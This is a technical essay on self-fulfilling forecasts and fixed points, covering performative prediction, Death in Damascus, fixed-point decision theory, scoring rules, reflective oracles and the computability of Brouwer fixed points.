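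For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability. Suppose someone replaced each patient's real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by that patient's announced probability. No test in the corresponding class could distinguish the real data from the simulated data, even though the forecasts had influenced the real outcomes.

To find such forecasts, the doctor uses K29 to announce a forecast for each new patient and observes what happens. After n patients she has n forecasting rules, one from each round, and for each future patient she picks one of them at random. Perdomo bounds the remaining error for any finite class of tests that vary continuously with the forecast. With 100 tests and a million patients, the error is at most about 0.022 on every test, with probability 99%. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of tests and the square of the number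 of patients.

The result assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the features x, that the features' distribution stays fixed, and that outcomes lie in a bounded range. It also assumes that a given forecast always has the same effect on a given kind of patient over time. The effect can still jump as the forecast changes. Schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Earlier methods generally excluded such cases. Perdomo requires only the tests to be continuous, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required the reaction to the forecast to be continuous.

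Passing the tests does not make a forecast useful. In one of Perdomo's examples, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every continuous test as closely as we like, because the errors of 0.01 in opposite directions cancel. But she always forecasts about 50%, and the event happens about half the time. Her average squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast has a larger one.

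Perdomo explains this with two standards. A forecasting rule is performatively stable if no rival in a chosen class would have had a smaller error on the outcomes that this rule produced. It is performatively optimal if no rival would have a smaller error on the outcomes that the rival itself would produce. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, passing suitable tests guarantees stability but not optimality. The coin-tossing forecaster is stable, because once the event happens half the time, 50% is the best forecast. If she always announced 0 instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and her squared error would be 0.01.

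Announcing 1 would be equally accurate, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a student graduating, the student has a 1% chance of graduating under one forecast and a 99% chance under the other. A school that judged the forecasts only by squared error would have no reason to prefer either.

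## Agents that predict their own choices

An agent making a decision can also predict her choice, and that prediction may change which option looks best. She then needs a choice that still looks best once she expects to make it. Election forecasters could often assume that voters react continuously to a forecast, but an agent who always picks the best option does not react continuously to her own beliefs.

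Suppose a walker loses 1 unit of value by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet. If her credence in rain is r, she loses 4r on average by leaving the umbrella at home. That loss varies continuously with r, but the better option switches abruptly when r passes 1/4. The jump causes no problem here because the weather does not depend on what she expects to do. When an option's value does depend on what she expects to do, the jump can leave her without a stable choice.

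### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An agent in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death wrote one of the two cities in an appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction of where she would be. She will die if she is in the city Death wrote down.

Under causal decision theory, she judges each option by its effects and treats whatever she cannot affect as fixed. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. If Death's predictions never fail, p is also her credence that the book names Aleppo. She therefore gives herself a chance of 1 − p of surviving in Aleppo and p of surviving in Damascus. Damascus looks better, by 0.7 to 0.3, if she is 70% sure that she will flee to Aleppo, and Aleppo looks better by the same margin if she is 70% sure that she will stay in Damascus.

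If she always does what looks best, her response map is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above it, as in the case of Alice's promotion. Alice's boss has a fixed policy at exactly 1/2, so filling the gap in Alice's response map changed the problem. Here both cities offer the same chance of survival at 1/2, so causal decision theory permits either choice and any random mixture of the two. This fills the gap without changing the problem, and 1/2 is a fixed point.

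The balance shifts if the cities differ in value. Suppose surviving is worth 10 in Damascus and 9 in Aleppo, because of the journey, and dying is worth 0. Damascus is then worth 10p and Aleppo 9(1 − p), which are equal when p is 9/19, or about 0.474. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) gives the same figure for a case in which fleeing lowers the payoff by one unit.

Other decision theories give a stable answer here. Evidential decision theory recommends the option she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Either choice is strong evidence that Death will be waiting, so she should stay and avoid the journey. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion for a different reason in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They object that the causal agent reasons as though Death could predict everything she does except her final decision.

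### Deliberation as a map

Brian Skyrms proposed that a causal agent should treat her changing opinions of her options as information and keep deliberating until those opinions stop changing. In one version, she averages the values of her options, weighting each by her credence that she will take it. If an option's value is above the average, she adds the difference to her credence that she will take that option. She then rescales the credences to add up to 1.

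Suppose both cities are equally good to survive in and she starts out 70% confident that she will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is worth 0.3, Damascus is worth 0.7, and the weighted average is 0.42. Damascus is 0.28 above the average, so her credence in Aleppo falls to 0.7/1.28, or about 0.547. Further updates lower it to 0.520, 0.509 and 0.505, approaching 1/2.

This map is continuous, even though the best choice can change abruptly with her credences, because an option that is only slightly better than average gains only a little credence. Brouwer's theorem therefore guarantees a fixed point for any finite number of options whose values vary continuously with her credences. At a fixed point, no option beats the average. If one did, the rescaling would lower the credence of every option with positive credence that did not, and there is always at least one such option. Every option she might take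 is therefore tied for best, and this state is called a deliberational equilibrium.

Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that deliberation will reach the fixed point. If the agent multiplies each excess by ten before adding it, her credence in Aleppo goes from 0.7 to 0.18, then 0.87, then 0.12, swinging farther from 1/2 each time.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) builds a decision theory on such equilibria. The theory is motivated by the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Standard game theory follows from this decision theory under certain conditions. The two are linked because in a Nash equilibrium, too, every move a player might make is tied for best, given how the others play.

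### A stable credence is not yet a decision

As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, on Skyrms's model an agent in Death in Damascus should end her deliberation with a credence of 1/2 in going to each city. She still has to be in one of them tomorrow, and the model does not put her in a special state of intention that some chancy process later turns into an act.

An agent who has a chance device can let it choose the city. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* contrasts this mixed act with a model by Skyrms and Simon Huttegger, in which the agent's only options are the two cities. Deliberation in that model leaves her undecided, and some philosophers do not consider this a flaw.

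The value of a chance device depends on what Death can predict. If Death cannot predict the result of a fair coin toss, tossing the coin gives the agent an even chance of surviving. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider an apparently random source that Death can predict and the agent can't. Using it makes her beliefs consistent, but she is still certain to die.

In another case, by Andy Egan, the tie at equilibrium disappears once the agent acts on it. Paul can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pushing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 95% chance that he is a psychopath if he pushes and 5% if he does not. When his credence that he will push is 1/22, his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. Pushing is then worth 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0, the same as not pushing, so he is in equilibrium. But if he then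 pushes, he becomes 95% confident that he is a psychopath, and pushing looks worth −94.5.

James Joyce accepts this consequence. On his view, a rational agent need only consider all the available evidence about what each act would cause, and may then choose an act she knows she will regret. Arntzenius's maxim forbids such a choice, which is why a mixed decision is attractive on his view. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the mixed decision that Arntzenius and David Wallace recommend depends on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. Joyce's version avoids a mysterious extra act, but it leaves the choice between tied options unexplained, and Paul's case shows that this choice can matter a great deal.

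### Choosing among consistent beliefs

The opposite difficulty arises for the yoga student whose handstand succeeds only if she expects it to, because she has to choose between two stable beliefs. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) lets her choose the one with the better outcome. Abram Demski wrote the main account of it, drawing on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and others.

An agent in FixDT starts with a response map rather than a probability assignment. The map represents her view of how the world would respond to each assignment she might adopt. She must adopt a fixed point of this map and, if there are several, choose the one with the highest expected utility. The yoga student can choose either 0 or 1 as her probability of success, so she chooses 1 and succeeds.

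FixDT's advice in Death in Damascus depends on what Death can predict. Suppose the probability that the agent flees equals her credence p that she will, so that every p is consistent. If Death can foresee her exact movements, she dies whatever p is, so she should set p to 0 and avoid the journey. If Death knows only p and goes to the city where she is more likely to be, her chance of surviving is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so she should choose 1/2 if the cities are equally good. Being certain of either choice would also be consistent, but she randomizes because it improves her chance of surviving.

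Demski requires the map to be continuous so that Brouwer's theorem applies. Continuity is easier to justify for the agent's beliefs than for the facts. The true response map of the probabilistic liar L drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2, but an agent with slightly limited self-knowledge could represent the drop as a steep slope. A set-valued map that satisfies Kakutani's conditions would also have a fixed point.

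FixDT can do without a separate list of actions by treating the events that depend on an agent's beliefs as its actions. Suppose a robot's motor runs exactly when the robot assigns a probability above 3/4 to the motor running. Certainty that the motor will run is then self-fulfilling, and so is certainty that it won't. The robot controls its motor by choosing between these beliefs.

### Bad beliefs that confirm themselves

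To control the motor this way, the robot has to know that its beliefs affect the motor. Demski doubts that an agent can always learn such facts, because it sees only what happens under the belief it adopts.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success at a task is 3p² − 2p³, where p is her confidence. The consistent beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1. She divides her trust equally between this map and a pessimistic one, p/2. The average of the two maps has its only fixed point at 0, so she adopts that confidence and always fails. Both maps predict failure at 0, so her failures give her no reason to trust the true map more. Another consistent belief appears only if she gives the true map a weight of at least 80%.

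Ordinary self-confidence can be self-fulfilling. *On decision-prediction fixed points* describes a person whose belief in her own competence leads her to improve, while doubt would lead her not to try, so either belief would turn out to be true.

To experiment with beliefs that are not fixed points, she would have to hold beliefs she expects to be wrong, which FixDT does not allow. Demski thinks she may be able to learn about attracting fixed points, which her beliefs approach if they start nearby and she corrects them repeatedly. A hypothesis that pushes her towards such a point tends to be right about the direction of her error, so it gains weight. Near a repelling point, such as 1/2 in this example, hypotheses that push her away gain weight instead.

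Whether a fixed point attracts forecasts is unrelated to whether its outcome is good. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them, so there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. A forecast of no runs is consistent, but a forecast of 100 leads to 105, and honestly correcting it makes the next forecast even higher. The network could forecast 10% fewer runs than it expects, but then it would not be reporting its real expectations, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

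Some readers were less troubled. One sketched how an agent could learn which of two systems it controls using only attracting points, and saw little wrong with that limit. Another compared an undiscovered fixed point to an absurd ritual that would bring about utopia but nobody has any reason to try. The comparison is fair for an obscure belief but weaker for the agent above, because she already gives half her trust to a map on which confidence would bring success.

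### Good scores without consistency

FixDT requires consistency, but rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not guarantee it. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence an event gets the best expected score by reporting her actual probability for it. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson pointed out in 2022 that proper scoring rules do not guarantee a fixed point when the report influences the event.

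In Perdomo's example, where no single forecast was exactly right, squared error favoured forecasts that made the event predictable. This proper scoring rule can do the same when a fixed point exists. Suppose that if a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5, and repeated correction converges to it. Her expected squared error is

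(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how wrong the report is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. The only consistent forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected error of any forecast. It exactly matches the probability that the bank fails, but the outcome is then as uncertain as it can be, so her expected error is 0.25. If she announces 0 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.2 and her expected error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Announcing 1 gives the same expected error.

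In follow-up work with Emery Cooper, they showed that the problem can be partly solved for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast has only a limited influence on the event, some proper scoring rules make the best report as close to a fixed point as we like. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. Another option is to reward performative stability in Perdomo's sense. A forecaster then gains nothing by changing the outcomes, and her best report is a fixed point.

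### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent whose success depends on other agents has to predict them too, while they are predicting her. A Bayesian agent does this by giving a prior probability to each hypothesis in some class and updating on what she sees. Her beliefs contain a grain of truth if the true hypothesis has a prior probability above 0. Her predictions of what she will observe then converge to the true probabilities. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of hypotheses that gives every agent a grain of truth about the others when each chooses the best strategy given her beliefs. The problem goes back to work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993.

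Simple classes fail because an agent that works out its best strategy is no longer in the class. Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each assumes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each estimates that probability from past moves and plays the best reply. Neither then plays heads with a fixed probability, so neither player's class contains the true hypothesis about the other. We could add players who reply to past frequencies, but the best strategy against this larger class may again lie outside it.

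A computable agent cannot give every computable hypothesis a positive prior probability. Suppose one program calculates her probability for each new bit of a sequence, and a second program always outputs the bit she considers less likely. She gives each of the second program's bits a probability of at most 1/2, so she gives its first n bits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. But if she gave a prior probability of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the second program generates the sequence, she would have to give its output a probability of at least 1/1000, however long it ran. These bounds contradict each other after ten bits, since 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024. The same argument rules out any prior probability above 0.

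Solomonoff induction avoids this contrarian because it is uncomputable. It mixes the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses such a mixture to choose the actions with the greatest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them describes another AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) write in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that its environments "can't contain other equally powerful systems", which they consider a fundamental flaw. A long series of impossibility results suggested that the difficulty was general.

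### How reflective oracles supply the grain of truth

Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, are an exception to this pattern. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein take as hypotheses all the environments that programs with such an oracle can produce. Because the oracle fills in the missing output of programs that never stop, a program with the oracle can sample from the mixture of all these hypotheses. It can also use the oracle to compare the expected values of actions. The agent that acts best on the mixture is therefore a program with the oracle, and an environment that contains such agents is among the hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves this for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below.

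The contrarian can now belong to the class. Suppose it has a weight of 0.1, and the other hypotheses together give the next bit a 60% chance of being 1. If the contrarian outputs 0, the agent's overall probability for a 1 is 0.54, so 0 is indeed the less likely bit. After seeing the 0, she raises the contrarian's weight to about 0.22. Suppose the other hypotheses again give a 1 a 60% chance. If the contrarian were certain to output 0, her overall probability for a 1 would be 0.47, and it should have output 1. If it were certain to output 1, her probability would be 0.69, and it should have output 0. The only consistent solution is a probability of exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering at random so that the contrarian outputs 1 about 14% of the time. The earlier contradiction disappears because the contrarian no longer produces a definite sequence.

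The agents must share one oracle, as they must for Nash equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* that the oracle in effect selects a fixed point of the agents' beliefs about one another, and that all the agents know which one. A grain of truth makes an agent's predictions accurate along the path that events actually take, but the agent may remain wrong about actions it never tries.

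### Agents with a model of themselves

AIXI predicts its environment but not its own actions, which it chooses by planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also learns to predict its own future actions from its past behaviour. At each step it takes the action that would be best if its later actions followed this prediction. Catt and colleagues proved that its performance approaches AIXI's under suitable assumptions. The grain-of-truth problem recurs within a single agent, because Self-AIXI is guaranteed to learn its own behaviour only if the policies it considers include its own.

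*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with a world that contains other agents. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes her, so it predicts both her actions and her observations. Her choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one of them thinks its copy will match its choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* always defect in this game because they compare actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate because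 they follow evidential decision theory, so the difference comes from the decision rule rather than the oracle.

They first assume a grain of truth and prove that the agents' play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given her own beliefs about the universe, including how her behaviour relates to that of others. They then construct agents that satisfy this assumption, using a reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes that may contain agents using the same kind of predictor. The construction builds on reflective oracles, covers all computable universes, and favours simpler ones.

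The preference for simplicity makes the agents expect to resemble one another. A program can describe two similar agents with less code than two unrelated ones, because it can reuse the shared part. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about her environment. This does not show that the agents will cooperate, because the link between policy and environment may be too weak for r to reach 5/7. The equilibrium is also subjective, so an agent who is sure that she will defect might never discover what would have happened if she had cooperated. The theorems concern ideal agents, although Meulemans and colleagues suggest that current AI models that predict both actions and observations resemble them imperfectly.

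### Can one space contain every policy?

Reflective oracles use computability to put agents and their policies in the same class. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked whether continuity could do the same. Suppose each agent observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions. Her policy gives the probability that she takes the first action for each agent she might observe, so it is a function from the space A of agents to the interval [0, 1]. Garrabrant wanted small changes in an agent to make only small changes in her policy, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent. Formally, the question is whether there is a space A with a continuous map e from A onto the space of all continuous functions from A to [0, 1].

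Such a space would connect the two kinds of fixed point in this subject, because Brouwer's theorem for a single probability would follow from a diagonal argument. The argument is an instance of William Lawvere's 1969 theorem, which generalizes the diagonal arguments behind Gödel's and Cantor's theorems. Let e(a)(b) be the probability that agent a takes the first action on meeting b, and let f be any continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. The rule "on meeting b, act with probability f(e(b)(b))" is a continuous policy, so some agent a follows it. When a meets a copy of herself, e(a)(a) = f(e(a)(a)), so e(a)(a) is a fixed point of f.

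A diagonal argument usually rules out such a list of policies by using a map f with no fixed point. If the only answers were 0 and 1, f could swap them, and if the answers lay on a circle, f could rotate it. But every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so the argument fails for probabilities when f is continuous.

The answer is no for a stricter version of the question, which requires agents and policies to correspond one to one and continuously in both directions. Lawvere's argument would then give a fixed point for every f that varied continuously with f, which Sam Eisenstat showed is impossible. For example, let f add a small number t to each probability, cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, so the chosen fixed point has to jump as t passes 0.

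A reader objected to the question itself. The best reply in matching pennies is discontinuous, so a space of continuous policies leaves out anyone who plays the game perfectly. Even a positive answer would therefore not have covered agents who always choose the best option.

McCallum (2020) also answered no to the original question in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, for every space A on which the set of continuous policies has a suitable topology, or notion of nearness. Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point directly from the map e, whereas proofs of Brouwer's theorem cannot in general be made constructive. The map e would therefore have to contain all the missing information, which McCallum argues is impossible.

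McCallum also got around this by giving the same set of agents two topologies, a finer one for agents who act and a coarser one for agents whom others observe. The agents are sequences of 0s and 1s of uncountable length, which McCallum admits may be too many for practical use. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that this version needs an extra condition. The policy f(e(b)(b)) uses b as both the actor and the observed agent, so it might be continuous only in the finer topology and fail to count as a policy.

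Changing the logic is another way to get a positive answer. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) construct a mathematical universe in which the whole numbers can serve as the agents, because some list indexed by the whole numbers contains every function from the whole numbers to [0, 1]. Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's there in a few lines. However, the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, fails in this universe, and no function on its real numbers can jump the way a best choice does.

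Eisenstat kept ordinary logic and replaced continuity with computability. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), the agents are programs with a reflective oracle, and a policy is any function from programs to probabilities that such a program can carry out by outputting 1 with the required probability. Because the oracle can fill in missing outputs, one procedure covers every policy. Eisenstat uses this procedure to derive Brouwer's theorem by Lawvere's argument, but notes that the derivation is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's theorem.

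Eisenstat's method also answers a stronger question that Garrabrant posed in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017). Garrabrant wanted a space that contains FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each opponent as often as that opponent cooperates with it. A space with every policy available does not necessarily contain FairBot, because FairBot's policy has to refer to FairBot itself. The space could also contain UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − q against an opponent that cooperates with it with probability q. When FairBot and UnfairBot meet, both cooperate half the time, though their meeting would be a paradox if they could only cooperate or defect outright.

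## Which consistent beliefs can be computed

FairBot and UnfairBot belong to a space of programs that consult a reflective oracle. The proof that such an oracle exists does not show how to build one. The theorems of Kakutani and Brouwer give no method for finding a fixed point, but a method sometimes exists, depending on how exact the answer has to be.

### Exact, near, or barely moved

Suppose a program can evaluate a continuous response map f on a square or cube of probabilities to any accuracy. We might want a program that computes an exact fixed point to as many digits as we like. We might instead settle for a point within a stated distance, such as 0.1, of some exact fixed point, or for an approximate fixed point, which f moves by at most ε.

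A search can always find an approximate fixed point if we have a modulus of continuity for f, which is a rule for how close two inputs must be to keep their outputs within a given distance. Suppose f acts on pairs of probabilities and never more than triples the distance between two pairs, measured by the larger of their two differences. Let ε be 0.01. We lay a grid with a spacing of 0.002 over the square, which gives 251,001 points. f has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and some grid point is within 0.001 of it. The output at that grid point is within 0.003 of the fixed point, so f moves the grid point by at most 0.004. If we calculate f at every grid point with an error of at most 0.002, at least one point will appear to move by 0.006 or less, and any point that does so really moves by at most 0.008, which is less than ε.

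With more probabilities the grid can become enormous, but the search still ends. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) point out in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* that Brouwer noticed that an approximate version of the theorem has a constructive proof. The exact theorem has none, even though Brouwer was a founder of intuitionism, which accepts only constructive proofs.

A point that f barely moves can be far from any fixed point. The map f(p) = 0.999p + 0.001 moves every probability by at most 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. A forecaster who announces 0 is wrong by only 0.001, which may be good enough. But if she keeps correcting her forecast, it will slowly approach 1.

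No general procedure can find a point near a fixed point of every continuous map, even for a single probability p. One example is the map f that adds a small number t to p and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Its only fixed point is 1 if t is positive and 0 if t is negative, while every point is fixed if t is 0. If a program could always return a point within 0.1 of a fixed point, then with t = 0 it would have to stop after reading the values of f to some finite accuracy, say nine decimal places. It could read the same digits if t were 10⁻¹² or −10⁻¹², so it would return the same answer in both cases, but no answer is within 0.1 of both 0 and 1.

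Repeated halving has this problem too, because it has to determine whether f(0.5) is above or below 0.5. If f(0.5) equals 0.5, a program that compares the two digit by digit runs forever.

Even so, every computable map of the interval has a computable fixed point, meaning one that some program can calculate to any accuracy. If f leaves some fraction unchanged, that fraction is a computable fixed point. Otherwise, the halving method works because each of its comparisons is eventually decided. A program therefore exists in either case, but we have no general way to tell which case applies.

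The task is easier when any two approximate fixed points, meaning points the map barely moves, must be close together. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) proves Brouwer's theorem constructively for roughly this class of maps. The lazy student's map, 0.9 − 0.6p, is an example. It moves p by 1.6 times the distance from p to the consistent belief, 0.5625, so a belief that moves by at most 0.0016 is within 0.001 of the consistent one.

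### Computable maps with no computable fixed point

With two probabilities, a computable map may have no computable fixed point. An example is easy to find if the map need not be computable. Moving every point of the square halfway towards a point that no program can calculate leaves only that point fixed. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, dismisses this example because no program can calculate the map either.

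V. P. Orevkov gave a better example in 1963. It starts with a list of intervals with rational endpoints, which a program can write out. The intervals overlap only at their endpoints. Together they contain every computable number from 0 to 1 but miss some uncomputable ones. Pairing the intervals gives rectangles that together contain every computable point of the square.

Orevkov used the rectangles to build, piece by piece, a map that sends every computable point to the edge of the square and leaves points on the edge where they are. The final map applies this one and then rotates the square by 90 degrees. A fixed point would have to lie on the edge, but the rotation moves every point on the edge, so no computable point is fixed. To calculate the map at a point, a program adds rectangles until the point is safely inside the finished part. The map is defined only at computable points and cannot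 be extended to a continuous map of the whole square, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply.

In 1985 Baigger constructed a computable map of the whole square from the same intervals. Stage n of the construction uses the rectangles from the first n intervals, and its target is the first point on the diagonal that these rectangles do not cover. The map moves points well inside the covered region towards this target, by distances that shrink to zero near the region's edge. Later stages extend the movement to more points and gradually redirect it towards new targets.

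Every computable point eventually lies well inside the covered region, so the map moves it. The targets converge to a diagonal point (v, v) that no program can calculate, and (v, v) is a fixed point of the map. The map acts like a pull towards (v, v) but uses only targets that a program can calculate.

This construction needs two dimensions because the direction of movement has to turn. On a line, movement can change from leftward to rightward only by passing through zero, which creates a fixed point. In the square, the fixed points of Baigger's map lie on horizontal and vertical lines of fixed points that run all the way across the square. None of them is isolated, because a program could calculate an isolated fixed point by searching a small square that contained no other.

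Brattka and colleagues prove that knowing a limit on the factor by which a map stretches distances makes its fixed points no easier to find, unless that factor is 1 or less. Averaging each point with its output helps explain why. Suppose a map f stretches distances up to a hundredfold. If we instead move each point only a ten-thousandth of the way towards its output, the new map has the same fixed points but stretches no distance by more than 1%.

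Nobody has suggested that voters or bank depositors respond to forecasts in the way Baigger's map describes. A response map given by a simple formula usually has a computable fixed point. But a reflective oracle has to handle all programs at once, so it cannot be computable.

### Dead ends in an infinite tree

Orevkov's intervals come from a tree whose paths can fork left or right at each level and can reach dead ends. Weak König's lemma is that every infinite tree of this kind has a path that goes on forever. We can prove this by choosing, at every fork, a side on which the tree is infinite. But a side may continue for a billion levels before all its paths reach dead ends, so we may not be able to tell which side to choose. In 1952 Stephen Kleene described an infinite tree that a program can draw level by level, but in which no program can follow a path forever.

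Potgieter shows how to turn a map f into a tree. We cut the square into quarters, cut each quarter into quarters, and so on. We drop a square once we have calculated that f moves every point in it. An infinite path through the remaining squares closes in on a fixed point. Baigger's map gives a tree like Kleene's.

We can also construct Orevkov's intervals from Kleene's tree. The binary digits of a computable number give a computable path, and in Kleene's tree every such path reaches a dead end. For each dead end, we take intervals that cover the numbers whose digits lead to it. These intervals miss the numbers whose digits follow an infinite path through the tree.

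Researchers in reverse mathematics study which axioms a theorem needs. They often start from a weak system called RCA₀, which roughly covers what we can prove with computable constructions. Brouwer's theorem and weak König's lemma are equivalent in this system, meaning that if we add either one as an axiom, we can prove the other. A program can carry out every finite stage of the search for a fixed point, but it has no general way to keep choosing a side of the tree that continues forever.

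This equivalence concerns what we can prove. Brattka and colleagues compare the tasks by whether a program that solves one could be used to solve the other. In two or more dimensions, finding a fixed point of a given map is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path in a given tree. In one dimension it is easier, equivalent to finding the crossing point in the intermediate value theorem.

A limit-computable reasoner can make the missing choices. It assumes that each part of the tree goes on forever until a finite search shows otherwise, then goes back and tries another part. Each level has only finitely many small squares, so the reasoner's choice at each level eventually stops changing. Every computable continuous map of a cube therefore has a limit-computable fixed point. For Baigger's map, one such point is (v, v), the limit of the map's targets.

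An existence theorem does not always guarantee a limit-computable solution. For example, every sequence of numbers from 0 to 1 has a cluster point, a value that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. But *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) describes Le Roux and Ziegler's result that some computable sequences have no limit-computable cluster point.

### Why no program can be a reflective oracle

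For each query (M, p), a reflective oracle indicates whether program M outputs 1 with probability above p. Suppose some program could compute all the oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. Let M be a program that tosses no coins and never consults the oracle, and consider the query (M, 1/2). The oracle must answer 1 with certainty if M outputs 1, and 0 with certainty if M outputs 0. If M runs forever, the oracle may give any answer.

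We could then write a sorting program S. Given M, S calculates the oracle's probability of answering 1 to within 1/3, then outputs 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. S would always stop, even if M does not, and its output would match M's whenever M outputs 0 or 1. But no such program can exist. If it did, we could write a program D that runs S on D's own code and outputs the opposite. D would always stop with output 0 or 1, and S would be wrong about it.

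Random answers don't solve this problem. The contrary program that queries the oracle about itself receives the result of a coin toss, so its own output becomes random. D instead calculates the coin's exact probability without querying the oracle, and acts on that. A reflective oracle can therefore be consistent only if no program can calculate the probabilities of its answers.

The oracle in Meulemans and colleagues' work is not computable either. If it were, their predictor would be computable and would give positive weight to every computable sequence. The contrarian program shows that no computable predictor can do this.

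### A reflective oracle in the limit

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds tables of tentative answers. A level-k table gives a probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. At level 3, each of the three queries has nine possible values, so there are 9³ = 729 tables.

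The algorithm tests a table by running the programs in its queries for k steps each, with the table in place of the oracle. A program that needs more time, or sends a query that the table doesn't cover, counts as having no output yet. The algorithm also subtracts a small margin from the probabilities of both answers to allow for rounding, which gives lower bounds on each program's chances of outputting 1 and 0. The table fails if, for some query (M, p), the lower bound on M's chance of outputting 1 is above p but the table does not answer 1 with certainty. A corresponding test applies to outputs of 0.

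Suppose a level-10 table includes the contrary program's query about itself, and the program finishes within ten steps. If the table answers 1 with probability 0.25, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 0.7495. The table then fails, because 0.7495 is above 1/2 and it should have answered 1 with certainty. Only a probability of exactly 1/2 passes.

When a table passes, the algorithm tries to extend it by one query. It halves the step size and may adjust each old value by at most one new step. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries a different table.

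Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives a table that passes at every level, so the search never runs out of tables. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm backtracks to it only finitely often. The table at each level therefore eventually stops changing, and the values converge to those of a reflective oracle. This is again a search for an infinite path in a tree, and the tree is infinite because a reflective oracle exists.

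We have no way to tell when a value has settled. For example, if a program outputs 1 after a million steps, a table that wrongly gives 0 for that program at p = 1/2 can pass every test until about level one million, and the algorithm then has to backtrack.

The algorithm also shows that no single method works with every reflective oracle to determine which programs stop, even among ordinary programs that never consult the oracle. If such a method existed, a program could use it with the limit-computable oracle to find when each tentative value had settled to a given accuracy. The program could then calculate the oracle's odds about itself and contradict them, as D does.

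Some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because their answers about programs that never stop can encode probabilities of any complexity.

### What this means for agents

If agents share the limit-computable oracle, their strategies are limit-computable too. Every computable game has limit-computable strategies that are each a best reply to the others. But to choose such strategies, the players would have to know one another's strategies from the start.

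*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the algorithm to programs with more than two outputs. It also proves that in a repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players who begin with suitable beliefs about one another eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that this follows if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper suggested, but did not prove, that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

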